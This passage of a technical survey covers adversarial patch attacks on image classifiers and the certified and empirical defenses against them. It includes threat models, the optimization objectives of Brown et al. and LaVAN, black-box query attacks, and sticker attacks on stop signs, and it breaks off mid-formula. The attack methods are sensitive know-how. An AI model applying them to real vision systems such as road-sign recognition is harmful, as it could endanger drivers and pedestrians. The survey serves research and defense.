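# Adversarial Patches Against Image Classifiers and the Certified Defenses Built to Stop Them

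## What a patch attacker may do and how a defense is measured

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses to make an image classifier give the wrong label. Brown and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 with a printed sticker. Using a sticker requires no access to the camera or the computer behind it, so researchers take patches seriously as an attack on systems that take input from the physical world. Some defenses are supported by experiments in which their designers attack them and report how many images still get the right label. Certified defenses come with a proof, image by image, that no patch of a stated size can change the label. To compare the two kinds, researchers must agree on what the attacker may do and what counts as robust, and both depend on how a classifier works.

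### From pixels to a label

A digital color image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier turns that list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Researchers call these scores logits. The simplest classifier, with which the lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025) introduce the subject, multiplies the pixel list x by a table of weights W and adds a constant b for each class:

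f(x, W) = Wx + b

A toy version in lecture slides by Batra has four pixels and three classes. The pixel values, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, are 56 and 231 in the top row and 24 and 2 in the bottom row. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, with a constant of 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. "Cat" scores −96.8 and "ship" 60.75 (the slide has 61.95, which omits the ship constant of −1.2), so the classifier labels the image "dog".

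This example is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose "dog" is correct and an attacker controls one pixel. The most damaging change is to raise the bottom-right pixel from 2 to 255. Its weight is 2.0 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so the cat score rises by 506 to 409.2, still 28.7 below the dog score. Every other single-pixel change leaves "dog" with a larger lead. Because each score changes linearly with each pixel, checking the two extreme values of every pixel is enough to prove that no one-pixel patch can change this label. A two-pixel patch can change it by setting the top-right pixel to 0 and the bottom-right pixel to 255, which gives "cat" 524.7 and "dog" 137.6. Certified defenses provide the same kind of proof for networks with millions of weights, whose scores do not change linearly with the pixels.

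Many classifiers convert logits into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so an attacker only has to raise one wrong class's logit above the correct class's to change the label.

### Receptive fields and local logits

Practical classifiers put many layers between the pixels and the logits. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across the output of the layer before it. The result is a grid of features, each a list of numbers computed from one part of the image. The part of the input image that can influence a given feature is that feature's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network whose layers form a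 single chain:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the kernel width of layer l, and each s is a stride, the number of positions the window moves at each step. Two layers with kernels three wide and strides of 1 give a width of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. If the first layer's stride is 2, the second layer adds 4 pixels instead of 2, and the width becomes 7.

A feature's receptive field widens quickly over dozens of layers. Among well-known image classifiers, Araujo and colleagues computed widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3. The last two are wider than the images those networks usually receive. Pixels near the center of the receptive field affect a feature more than pixels near the edge, because they reach it by more paths through the layers.

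A typical convolutional network averages its grid of features and passes the average through a final linear layer to get the logits. Because both steps are linear, the network can instead apply the final layer to the features at each location and then average the results. The scores at each location are called its local logits, and their average equals the ordinary logits exactly. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) used this arrangement in BagNet, a network with receptive fields of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels, so that people could trace its decisions to parts of the image. Small receptive fields also help defenders, because a patch can alter only the local logits whose receptive fields it overlaps, which limits how many it can alter in a BagNet. A patch can alter most of the local logits in ResNet-50.

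Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, tested the attack on an undefended ResNet-50. For each of 5,000 photographs, they optimized a patch covering 3% of the pixels at each of five random positions and kept the most effective patch. The network mislabeled 99.9% of the images.

### The image collections

Those photographs came from ImageNet, the standard test for classifiers of everyday scenes. The version in common use has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Patch researchers usually measure accuracy on the validation images, or a sample of them, which they often call test images. They resize and crop the photographs to 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels. ImageNette is a subset with 9,469 training and 3,925 validation images in ten classes that are easy to tell apart, such as church, golf ball and parachute.

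CIFAR-10 is much coarser. It has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. MNIST, which is older and easier still, has grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

Accuracy depends heavily on the image collection used for testing. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that an undefended vision transformer (a network that uses a mechanism called attention to relate blocks of pixels to one another) scored 84.8% on ImageNet, 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNette. Random guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and about 10% on the other two, which have ten each. Strong results on ten classes may therefore be weak evidence of how well a defense works on a thousand.

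### Faint changes everywhere, or free changes in one place

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err even though a person would still recognize it. In the best-known case, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The picture still looks like a panda, but the network labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Attacks of this type may change every pixel but must keep the total change small. A common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε. This rule bounds the L∞ norm of the change, one of a family of size measures written Lp.

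A patch attack leaves most of the image unchanged but lets the attacker alter the pixels in one region in any way. A proof that no faint change can fool a classifier therefore gives almost no assurance against patches, since the change to a single pixel may exceed ε many times over. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, consider whole-image changes unrealistic for attacks on physical objects, because someone with stickers or paint controls only the object's surface, which may fill a small part of the picture.

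### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. For patches, the PatchGuard paper of Xiang and colleagues writes the attacked image x′ as

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″

where x is the original image, x″ is an image of the attacker's choosing, and p is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with the same width and height as the image. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where p is 1, the original pixel vanishes and the attacker's takes its place. Where p is 0, the original pixel remains. (The PatchCleanser paper of Xiang and colleagues uses the opposite convention, with zeros inside the patch. The set of possible attacks is the same.)

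The ones in p form a single contiguous region, in most papers a square, and the attacker may put it anywhere, including on top of the object that determines the label. The defender knows an upper limit on the region's size but not its position or content. Chiang and colleagues point out that a proof for squares also holds for any shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

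The attacker succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, is harder to carry out, so a defense that stops untargeted attacks also stops targeted ones. The attacker may design a new patch for each image. A single patch designed to work on many images is a more constrained attack, so the same proofs cover it.

Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the model, its weights and the full details of the defense. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but a guarantee proved against a white-box attacker also holds against any less informed attacker using a patch of the same size. The assumption also covers adaptive attacks, which are designed against the defense as well as the model.

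### Patch sizes

Papers give patch size in pixels or as a share of the image, and pixel counts mean little without the image resolution. An n-by-n patch in an m-by-m image covers n²/m² of it and can sit in (m − n + 1)² positions.

| Image | Patch | Share of pixels | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 × 299 (ImageNet) | 42 × 42 | 1.97% | 66,564 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 32 × 32 | 2.04% | 37,249 |
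| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 5 × 5 | 2.44% | 784 |
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 2 × 2 | 0.39% | 961 |
| 28 × 28 (MNIST) | 5 × 5 | 3.19% | 576 |

The top two rows describe nearly the same attack, and both are called a 2% patch. The 42-pixel patch would cover 3.5% of a 224-pixel image. These percentages make patches sound smaller than they look, because a square covering 2% of an image has sides about 14% as long as the image's.

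### Clean, empirical and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier, with its defense in place, labels correctly. What a defender would like to know in addition is the accuracy against the best possible attacker. Chiang and colleagues define it as a worst case taken separately for each image. In the notation used above, with D for the defended classifier and y for the correct label:

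true robust accuracy = average over images of min over p and x″ of 1[D(x′) = y]

The bracket equals 1 when the label is correct and 0 when it is wrong, so an image counts only if the label stays correct under every allowed patch. Testing every patch is infeasible because a 5-by-5 color patch holds 75 numbers with 256 possible values each, which makes about 10¹⁸⁰ patches at each of the 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image.

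Researchers approach the figure from two sides instead. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images still labeled correctly under the attacks somebody has tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out every patch in the threat model. An invented set of 100 test images shows how the measures relate:

| What is true of the images | Number | Clean | Empirical | True | Certified |
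|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label even without a patch | 10 | no | no | no | no |
| The attack tried changes the label | 20 | yes | no | no | no |
| Only an untried patch would change it | 8 | yes | yes | no | no |
| No patch changes it, but no proof exists | 12 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No patch changes it, and a proof exists | 50 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Accuracy** | **100** | **90%** | **70%** | **62%** | **50%** |

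Empirical accuracy is higher than the true robust accuracy of 62% because it counts eight images that a better attacker would break, so better attacks can only lower it toward 62%. Certified accuracy is too low because it leaves out twelve images that are safe but haven't been proved safe. A sharper proof of the same defense can only raise it toward 62%. In a real experiment, we can measure clean accuracy (90%), empirical accuracy (70%) and certified accuracy (50%), but not true robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is an upper bound on the other three, since the attacker may leave the image alone. Dividing certified by clean accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that are certified, here 50/90 or about 56%, which separates the strength of the proofs from the quality of the underlying classifier.

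Empirical accuracy is an upper bound on a defense's true accuracy under attack, and it can be far above it. Chiang and colleagues retested Local Gradient Smoothing, a defense that suppresses image regions where pixel values change sharply. Its empirical accuracy on ImageNet was 78% against a standard attack with 42-by-42 patches, but fell to 14% once the attack took the smoothing into account.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports both bounds for a ResNet-50 inside the PatchCleanser defense, tested on 2,000 German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. Clean accuracy was 93.7%, empirical accuracy 85.7% and certified accuracy 60.0%. The true accuracy under attack lies between the last two figures, and 85.7% is probably too high an estimate because the attack targeted the network without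 its defense. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 inside the same defense, the three figures were 96.1%, 74.6% and 4.8%. The gap of about 70 points between that model's empirical and certified accuracy is too wide to show whether the classifier is fragile or only hard to certify.

A certified figure does not depend on guesses about attacks. Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a patch covering 2% of the image. This means the defense labels those images correctly whatever the attacker paints and wherever the patch goes. Guaranteeing the correct label is harder than guaranteeing an alarm that something is wrong. But the certification procedure requires the correct label, which is not available for new pictures from a camera in use. For those pictures, the 62.1% is an estimate of how often the defense would hold, and it does not identify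 which ones it will hold on.

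## The patch of Brown et al. and the attacks that followed

Several physical attacks came before the adversarial patch. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames that made face-recognition software mistake the wearer for another person. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from many angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign. Each attack was tied to a particular object. The glasses were designed for one attacker's face, the turtle had to be made from scratch, and the stickers suited one kind of sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that could be placed next to any object. One person could compute it and post it online,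 and others could print and use it without knowing the scene in advance.

### The objective, term by term

Brown and colleagues look for the patch p̂ that solves

p̂ = arg max over p of E [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

In the formula, A(p, x, l, t) is the image made by applying a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch p and pasting the result over the image x at location l. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the classifier then gives to ŷ, the wrong class the attacker wants. E averages the log of this probability over training images, random locations and random transformations. The best patch is the one with the highest average.

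There are too many combinations to average over all of them, so at each step the computer samples a few images, locations and transformations. It pastes in the current patch, calculates how a slight change to each patch pixel would affect the log-probability, and shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the log-probability. The network's weights stay fixed. The averaging technique, called expectation over transformation, comes from Athalye's group. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the patch attack as a combination of this technique and the eyeglass method.

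The logarithm gives extra weight to the scenes where the patch works badly. Raising the target's probability from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-probability, as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. Improving the patch on images it already fools therefore adds little to the objective.

Brown and colleagues call their patches universal, robust and targeted, and each word corresponds to a part of the formula. A universal patch works in any scene, so the formula averages over images. A robust patch keeps working when somebody moves, turns or resizes it, so the formula also averages over locations and transformations. "Robust" describes the attack here, although in "robust accuracy" it describes the classifier. A targeted patch makes the classifier output a label the attacker chose, ŷ. For an untargeted attack, the attacker would minimize the log-probability of the correct class instead.

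A universal patch has to work on many images and in many positions, so an attacker who knows the exact image can design a patch that is smaller and more effective.

### Toasters and bananas

Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the single-model setting, they trained and tested a patch on the same network. In the ensemble setting, they trained one patch on all five networks and averaged its success across them. In the held-out setting, they trained a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth to simulate a black-box attack. As a control, they used an ordinary picture of a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 random test images and counted how often the network gave the target label.

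The optimized patches did far better than the toaster picture, so they don't work merely by showing the network a toaster. But they had to be large. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that they needed to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases when the attacker has the model. A square of that size has sides almost a third as long as the image's. Fooling a held-out network was even harder. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) reports that the patches trained on four networks did not fool the fifth at a high rate when they covered less than 10% of the image.

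Another study found the same result when comparing patches with the control. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, trained stickers for ten randomly chosen classes on VGG-19 and Inception v3 and pasted them at random positions into about a thousand test images. Brown et al.'s method and their own performed about equally well, and both outperformed a pasted photograph of the target.

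For the best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues printed a toaster patch on a standard color printer. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 classified the photo as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the patch to the table, VGG16 classified the new photo as "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch, so this was a white-box attack. The demonstration shows that a patch can still work after being printed and photographed, but not how often physical patches succeed.

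They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition phone app whose network they had not used in training. The sticker had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest that printing may partly explain the limited effect, since they had not optimized the patch for colors a printer can reproduce.

An attacker can also make a patch look harmless. Brown and colleagues added a constraint that keeps the patch close to a chosen starting picture, and produced patches that looked like a tie-dyed peace sign. These patches kept much of their effectiveness but needed more space. Karmon estimated that they had to cover about 35% of the image to reach the same 90% success rate. The attacker may not need the disguise, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and a passer-by might mistake a garish sticker for art.

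### LaVAN: 2% of the image

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how little of an image an attacker has to control, and did not try to print their patches. Their attack, LaVAN (for "localized and visible adversarial noise"), used a patch of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area, placed near a corner so that it was unlikely to cover the main object. The attack optimizes logits instead of probabilities. It raises the target class's logit while lowering that of the class the network currently predicts, which they found sped up the search.

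In the first experiment, they computed a separate patch for each combination of image, target class and location. Inception v3 predicted the target class in 91% of cases, with at least 90% confidence in 79%, and no longer predicted the original label in 98%. But shifting a patch by a single pixel in any direction restored the original label with high confidence.

A second limit on these figures is that the patches could contain values outside the range an image file can store, which Karmon and colleagues compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. The usual threat model for patches rules this out because the attacker has to supply a valid image.

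Their second experiment included patches within the normal range. They trained one patch per target class on 100 images, placing it at random locations, much as Brown and colleagues had done, and tested it in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The network misclassified the image in 78.9% of cases and chose the target class in 74.1%. This is a strong result for patches covering 2% of the pixels, but they were not rotated, resized or photographed, and they worked only on the network they were trained on.

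The attack's success depended heavily on the target class. On pictures of bananas, a "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time and a "volcano" patch 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball is recognizable from local texture, which fits into a small square, while a volcano is recognizable mainly from its overall shape.

### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

All of these successes relied on the network's gradients, which the owner of a commercial system rarely shares. An attacker without them can build a patch using other networks and hope that it also fools the target, or can send the target many trial images and learn from its outputs.

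Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, measured transfer on a large scale. They trained ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, 5% of a 224-pixel image, on three older networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). They then pasted the patches into 5,000 ImageNet images and ran 127 networks on the results. Some of their figures:

| Network | Used to train the patches? | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Target label reached |
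|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| Inception v3 | no | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | no | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained against faint changes | no | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |

The patches greatly reduced the accuracy of unfamiliar networks but seldom produced the label the attacker wanted. The highest rate at which they produced that label was 10.6% among the twelve unfamiliar networks that Pintor and colleagues examined in detail. The fourth column overstates the networks' robustness, since an attack aimed directly at each network would make the figures much lower.

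Attacks that query the target model work better than attacks transferred from another model. In 2016, Fawzi and Frossard introduced the earliest query attack, which covered parts of the image with single-color rectangles and searched at random for positions that changed the label. Yang and colleagues replaced the random search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward which positions to try. Gray rectangles covering an average of 6.6% of the image reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to zero. They were nearly useless for targeted attacks, and even with the color optimized and about 18% of the image covered, only 25.9% of images got the target label. Yang and colleagues explain that a plain rectangle removes information about the correct class but adds none about the target class.

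They therefore gave the program a dictionary of textures, 30 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, from which it could cut small squares. Untargeted attacks now brought four networks below 1% accuracy while covering an average of about 3% of the image and using about 1,000 queries. Targeted attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, covering about 10% of the image and using 8,000 to 9,000 queries. The program could place up to eight or ten separate squares, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for a single patch.

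The same study shows that a defense against faint changes helps little against patches. One network it attacked was a ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues had trained to resist faint changes. A standard faint-change attack with full access to the network left it at 45.5% accuracy, while colored rectangles covering an average of 0.48% of the image cut its accuracy from 61.6% to zero.

Yang's attack needs the network's scores. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker sees only the final label. Its method, DevoPatch, copies a rectangle from a photograph of another class onto the same place in the image under attack, so it only has to find the positions of two opposite corners instead of calculating the patch's pixels. It starts with ten large rectangles that already produce the wrong label. It then combines their coordinates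 and shifts them slightly, keeping a new rectangle if it still produces the wrong label and is smaller than the worst of the ten.

On 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly, this attack succeeded every time, with about 1,300 queries. The rectangles averaged 10.0% of the image for an untargeted attack on ResNet-152 and 23.8% for a targeted one. The targeted result is less impressive because a rectangle that fills about a quarter of the image and comes from a photograph of the target class may well show the target object, in which case the new label is hardly a mistake.

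Attackers who rely on queries to the classifier can also make universal patches. *Sparse-RS* (2020) introduced a random search that finds universal targeted patches without a substitute network. *BB-Patch* (2024) instead uses queries to estimate how the classifier's loss responds to changes in the patch. It proposes, among other uses, a printed patch that a driver sticks to a dash camera to mislead a distracted-driving detector.

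### Stickers on traffic signs

Road signs are an obvious target because anyone can reach them, but they are difficult to attack because a car's camera captures them from changing distances and angles and in all kinds of light. Eykholt and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over real photographs of a sign under varied conditions, as well as artificial crops and brightness changes. They argue that artificial transformations alone can miss physical effects.

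To choose where to put the stickers, they first let the optimizer change the whole surface of the sign, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty pushes most changes to zero, and those that remain mark the places where the classifier is most vulnerable. They then confined the attack to sticker-shaped areas at those places and optimized again. Another term penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce. For each color in the design, it multiplies the distances to all printable colors, so the penalty is zero when the color matches one of them.

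The resulting black and white stickers resembled graffiti. A network called LISA-CNN, which had 91% accuracy on its test set of American signs, classified the altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every image from the laboratory tests and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. A second network, for German signs, failed in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames.

Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves, so these rates do not carry over to the sign recognition in commercial cars. Their classifiers also received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car needs a detector, a network that both locates and names objects in a full scene. Lu and colleagues objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the attack did not fool commonly used detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied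 that they had claimed success only against classifiers, and they later extended their method to a detector called YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) leaves the sign unaltered and puts a sticker with small dots on the camera instead.

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, tested whether plain black or white rectangles in one fixed place could make a classifier misread any sign. They pasted rectangles of many sizes into Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, and tried every position that fits on all three. For almost every combination of one or two stickers, they found a shared position that made LISA-CNN misread all three signs, most often as a pedestrian crossing. But three images and one small network are weak evidence that the stickers would work on any sign. The most effective single black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign,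 and covering about a fifth of a sign may be enough to cause errors without any special vulnerability.

### Why a small patch is enough

Surprisingly, a patch covering only 2% or 3% of the pixels can determine the classifier's label despite the rest of the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this to how researchers set up image classification. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and a patch can be far more salient than any real object.

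Karmon and colleagues tested this idea by trying to repair attacked images. They adjusted all the pixels, a little at a time, in whatever direction moved the network's output back toward the original label, and recorded where the adjustments fell. If the network were responding only to the patch, they should have fallen mostly inside it. In an image of a killer whale that the network had labeled a baseball, many also fell outside the patch, along the whale's body. In other images, most fell outside the patch. These results count against the salience explanation but don't refute it. The method measures the effect of small changes, and a patch may dominate the result so completely that small changes to it make no difference.

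Xiang and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation, based on an attack in which patches covering 3% of the image made ResNet-50 mislabel 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. They took the class with the highest local logit at each location as the local prediction. This prediction was wrong at 59.9% of locations without a patch and at 84.4% with one. Most of ResNet-50's receptive fields include the patch, but it is often far from their center, where it has little influence. Some local predictions therefore stayed correct.

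On ImageNette, the patch raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%, which only partly explains why the network mislabeled 99.1% of the images. Xiang and colleagues found that the patches also create extremely large local logits for the wrong class. The network averages the local logits without limiting how much any one location can contribute.

Suppose that a network has 49 locations, and that at each of them the correct class scores 10 and some wrong class scores 2. The averages are 10 and 2, so the network labels the image correctly. Now a patch raises the wrong class's score to 40 at 12 of the locations and changes nothing else. The wrong class's average becomes (12 × 40 + 37 × 2) / 49, or about 11.3, and the network chooses it, even though the correct class still scores higher at the other 37 locations. Smaller receptive fields alone would not solve the problem,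 because an attacker who controlled only one location could still win by pushing the wrong class's score there above 394.

### Vision transformers and recent tests

Vision transformers cut the image into blocks, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each block into a list of numbers called a token. Attention then updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. A patch that fills one block can therefore affect every other token in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network its influence spreads as receptive fields widen layer by layer. An attacker can also design the patch to receive large weights.

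Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared a transformer called DeiT-small with a ResNet-50 of similar size and accuracy. They trained both in exactly the same way, having found that differences in training alone can change robustness. Then they attacked one or more blocks of images that both networks had classified correctly, with full access to the networks. The share of images whose label changed was:

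| Blocks attacked | Share of pixels | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 77.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformers were consistently more fragile than the ResNets. Patches worked about equally well anywhere in the image against the transformers, but best near the center against the ResNets.

Gu and colleagues also measured what share of each network's sensitivity to small pixel changes lay inside an attacked block. It was 0.42% for ResNet-50, slightly less than the block's share of the image, and 1.98% for DeiT-small, almost four times the block's share. Brown and his colleagues' idea that patches work by being salient therefore seems to describe transformers better than the convolutional networks they proposed it for.

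Ordinary corruption, by contrast, affected ResNet-50 more than DeiT-small. When Gu and colleagues applied noise, blur and similar corruptions to 96 of the 196 blocks, the label changed for 18.2% of images with ResNet-50 and 7.4% with DeiT-small. Attention apparently gives little weight to irrelevant parts of an image unless they have been optimized to attract it. This may explain why DevoPatch, which pastes in pieces of real photographs, had to cover 13.8% of the image to fool a vision transformer but 10.0% to fool a ResNet-152.

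Newer transformers are still vulnerable. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted four of them to decide whether a picture shows a person, and optimized a patch for each with simulated creases, as if it were printed on clothing. The patches made the networks miss between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people, and DINOv3, the most recent of the four, missed 65.2%. But the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, and a patch that large can hide the person, so the results are little evidence of how well a patch covering 2% would work.

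For targeted attacks, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) describes a generator network that produces a plausible-looking patch from a photograph and a target class. It reports high success on both convolutional networks and vision transformers without access to their gradients, which would be a large improvement on the transfer that Pintor and colleagues measured. To protect transformers, *Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes a defense against several patches at once. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) proposes applying random transformations to suspicious tokens, on the grounds that a small printed sticker can still reliably fool an undefended model.

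## Defenses judged only by the attacks tried on them

The first patch defenses tried to find the patch and remove it before the classifier labeled the image. This seemed promising because a patch that overrides everything else in a photograph should stand out, either in its influence on the classifier or in its appearance. Digital Watermarking looks for unusual influence and Local Gradient Smoothing for unusual appearance. Both did well until someone designed attacks specifically against them.

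### Masking and smoothing

*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) compared a patch to a watermark stamped on a photograph and looked for a way to remove it. The defense, Digital Watermarking, first computes a saliency map, which uses gradients to estimate how much each pixel influences the predicted class. The influential pixels are fairly scattered in an ordinary photograph but cluster on the patch in an attacked one. The defense selects the pixels whose estimated influence is above a threshold, fills small holes between them, discards regions that are too small, and blacks out the regions that remain. The classifier then labels the masked image.

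Hayes's defense stopped about 95% of targeted attacks but only 63% of untargeted ones in a test on 400 ImageNet images, with a VGG-19 network and attacks covering 2% of the image. Hayes suggests that untargeted attacks are harder to find because they stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves a weaker signal in the saliency map. The defense also reduced clean accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%.

Local Gradient Smoothing ignores the classifier and looks only at the picture. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that pixel values tend to change sharply from one pixel to the next inside a patch. They measure this with the image gradient, which combines the horizontal and vertical rates of change at each pixel:

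‖∇x‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

Here a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. They rescale the result so that the smoothest point in the image gets 0 and the sharpest gets 1, and call it g(x). The defense then darkens each pixel in proportion:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λ · g(x))

The constant λ sets the strength of the smoothing, and λ · g(x) is capped at 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with value 200 and a gradient of 0.3 drops to 200 × (1 − 0.69) = 62, and any pixel with a gradient above about 0.43 turns black. Applying this to the whole image would damage ordinary edges and textures, so Naseer and colleagues divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and darken only those whose average gradient exceeds 0.1.

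In a test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with LaVAN patches covering 2% of the image, smoothing raised the accuracy of Inception v3 under attack from 11.0% to 70.9% but reduced its clean accuracy from 75.6% to 71.1%. Digital Watermarking scored 67.7% on attacked images in the same test and only 52.8% on clean ones. It did worse on clean images because it masks the most influential region, which in a clean photograph is usually the object itself.

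### Attacks that take the defense into account

Both studies considered an attacker who knows about the defense. Hayes reasoned that such an attacker couldn't improve a patch once the defense masked it, because the classifier's output would no longer show how. Scattering the altered pixels got around the masking, but only when the attacker could spread them well beyond a small region. With 2% of the image's pixels altered, the defense stopped 91.2% of attacks when those pixels had to stay within an area covering 5% of the image, but only 4.6% when they could be anywhere.

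Naseer and colleagues tested Local Gradient Smoothing with a method that Athalye's group had developed to attack defenses against faint changes to an image. The attack applies the defense when computing the classifier's output but ignores it when calculating how to change the pixels. It succeeded on 18% of 1,000 images with the defense and 88% without it.

Chiang and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same two networks. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image, which makes the attacker weaker than in the usual threat model. A standard attack aimed at the undefended network roughly reproduced the published results. Then they took each defense into account:

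| Defense | Attack designed against the defense? | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | no | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | no | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The original tests missed this weakness because their attacks could not search for patches properly. Such an attack improves a patch step by step, using information about how small changes to it would affect the final scores. Masking and thresholding hide that information, so the search stalls even though an effective patch may exist. Chiang and colleagues gave the search a usable signal again. For Digital Watermarking, they used the approximation from Athalye's group, which Hayes had not tried. For Local Gradient Smoothing, where Naseer and colleagues had already tried it,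 they calculated the effect of the smoothing itself.

Yu, Chen and colleagues got a similar result for Local Gradient Smoothing in their 2021 paper, *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*. They attacked ResNet-50 with universal patches covering 5% of the image. The network's accuracy was 0.3% without a defense and 1.0% with Local Gradient Smoothing. Digital Watermarking raised it to 32.3%, but accuracy on clean images with that defense was only 42.4%.

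Both defenses also rely on cues that an attack may not produce. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, point out that the black and white stickers of Eykholt and colleagues are too plain for a defense that looks for sharp changes to detect. The stickers don't necessarily attract the classifier's attention either. On one pedestrian crossing sign, the stickers shifted the classifier's attention to an area outside the sign, so masking the most influential region would have left them in place.

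### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training doesn't try to find the patch. It attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the correct label anyway, so there is no separate masking step to hide information from the attacker. Written with the attacked image x′ from the threat model, the goal is to find weights w that minimize

average over images of [ max over p and x″ of L(f(x′; w), y) + L(f(x; w), y) ]

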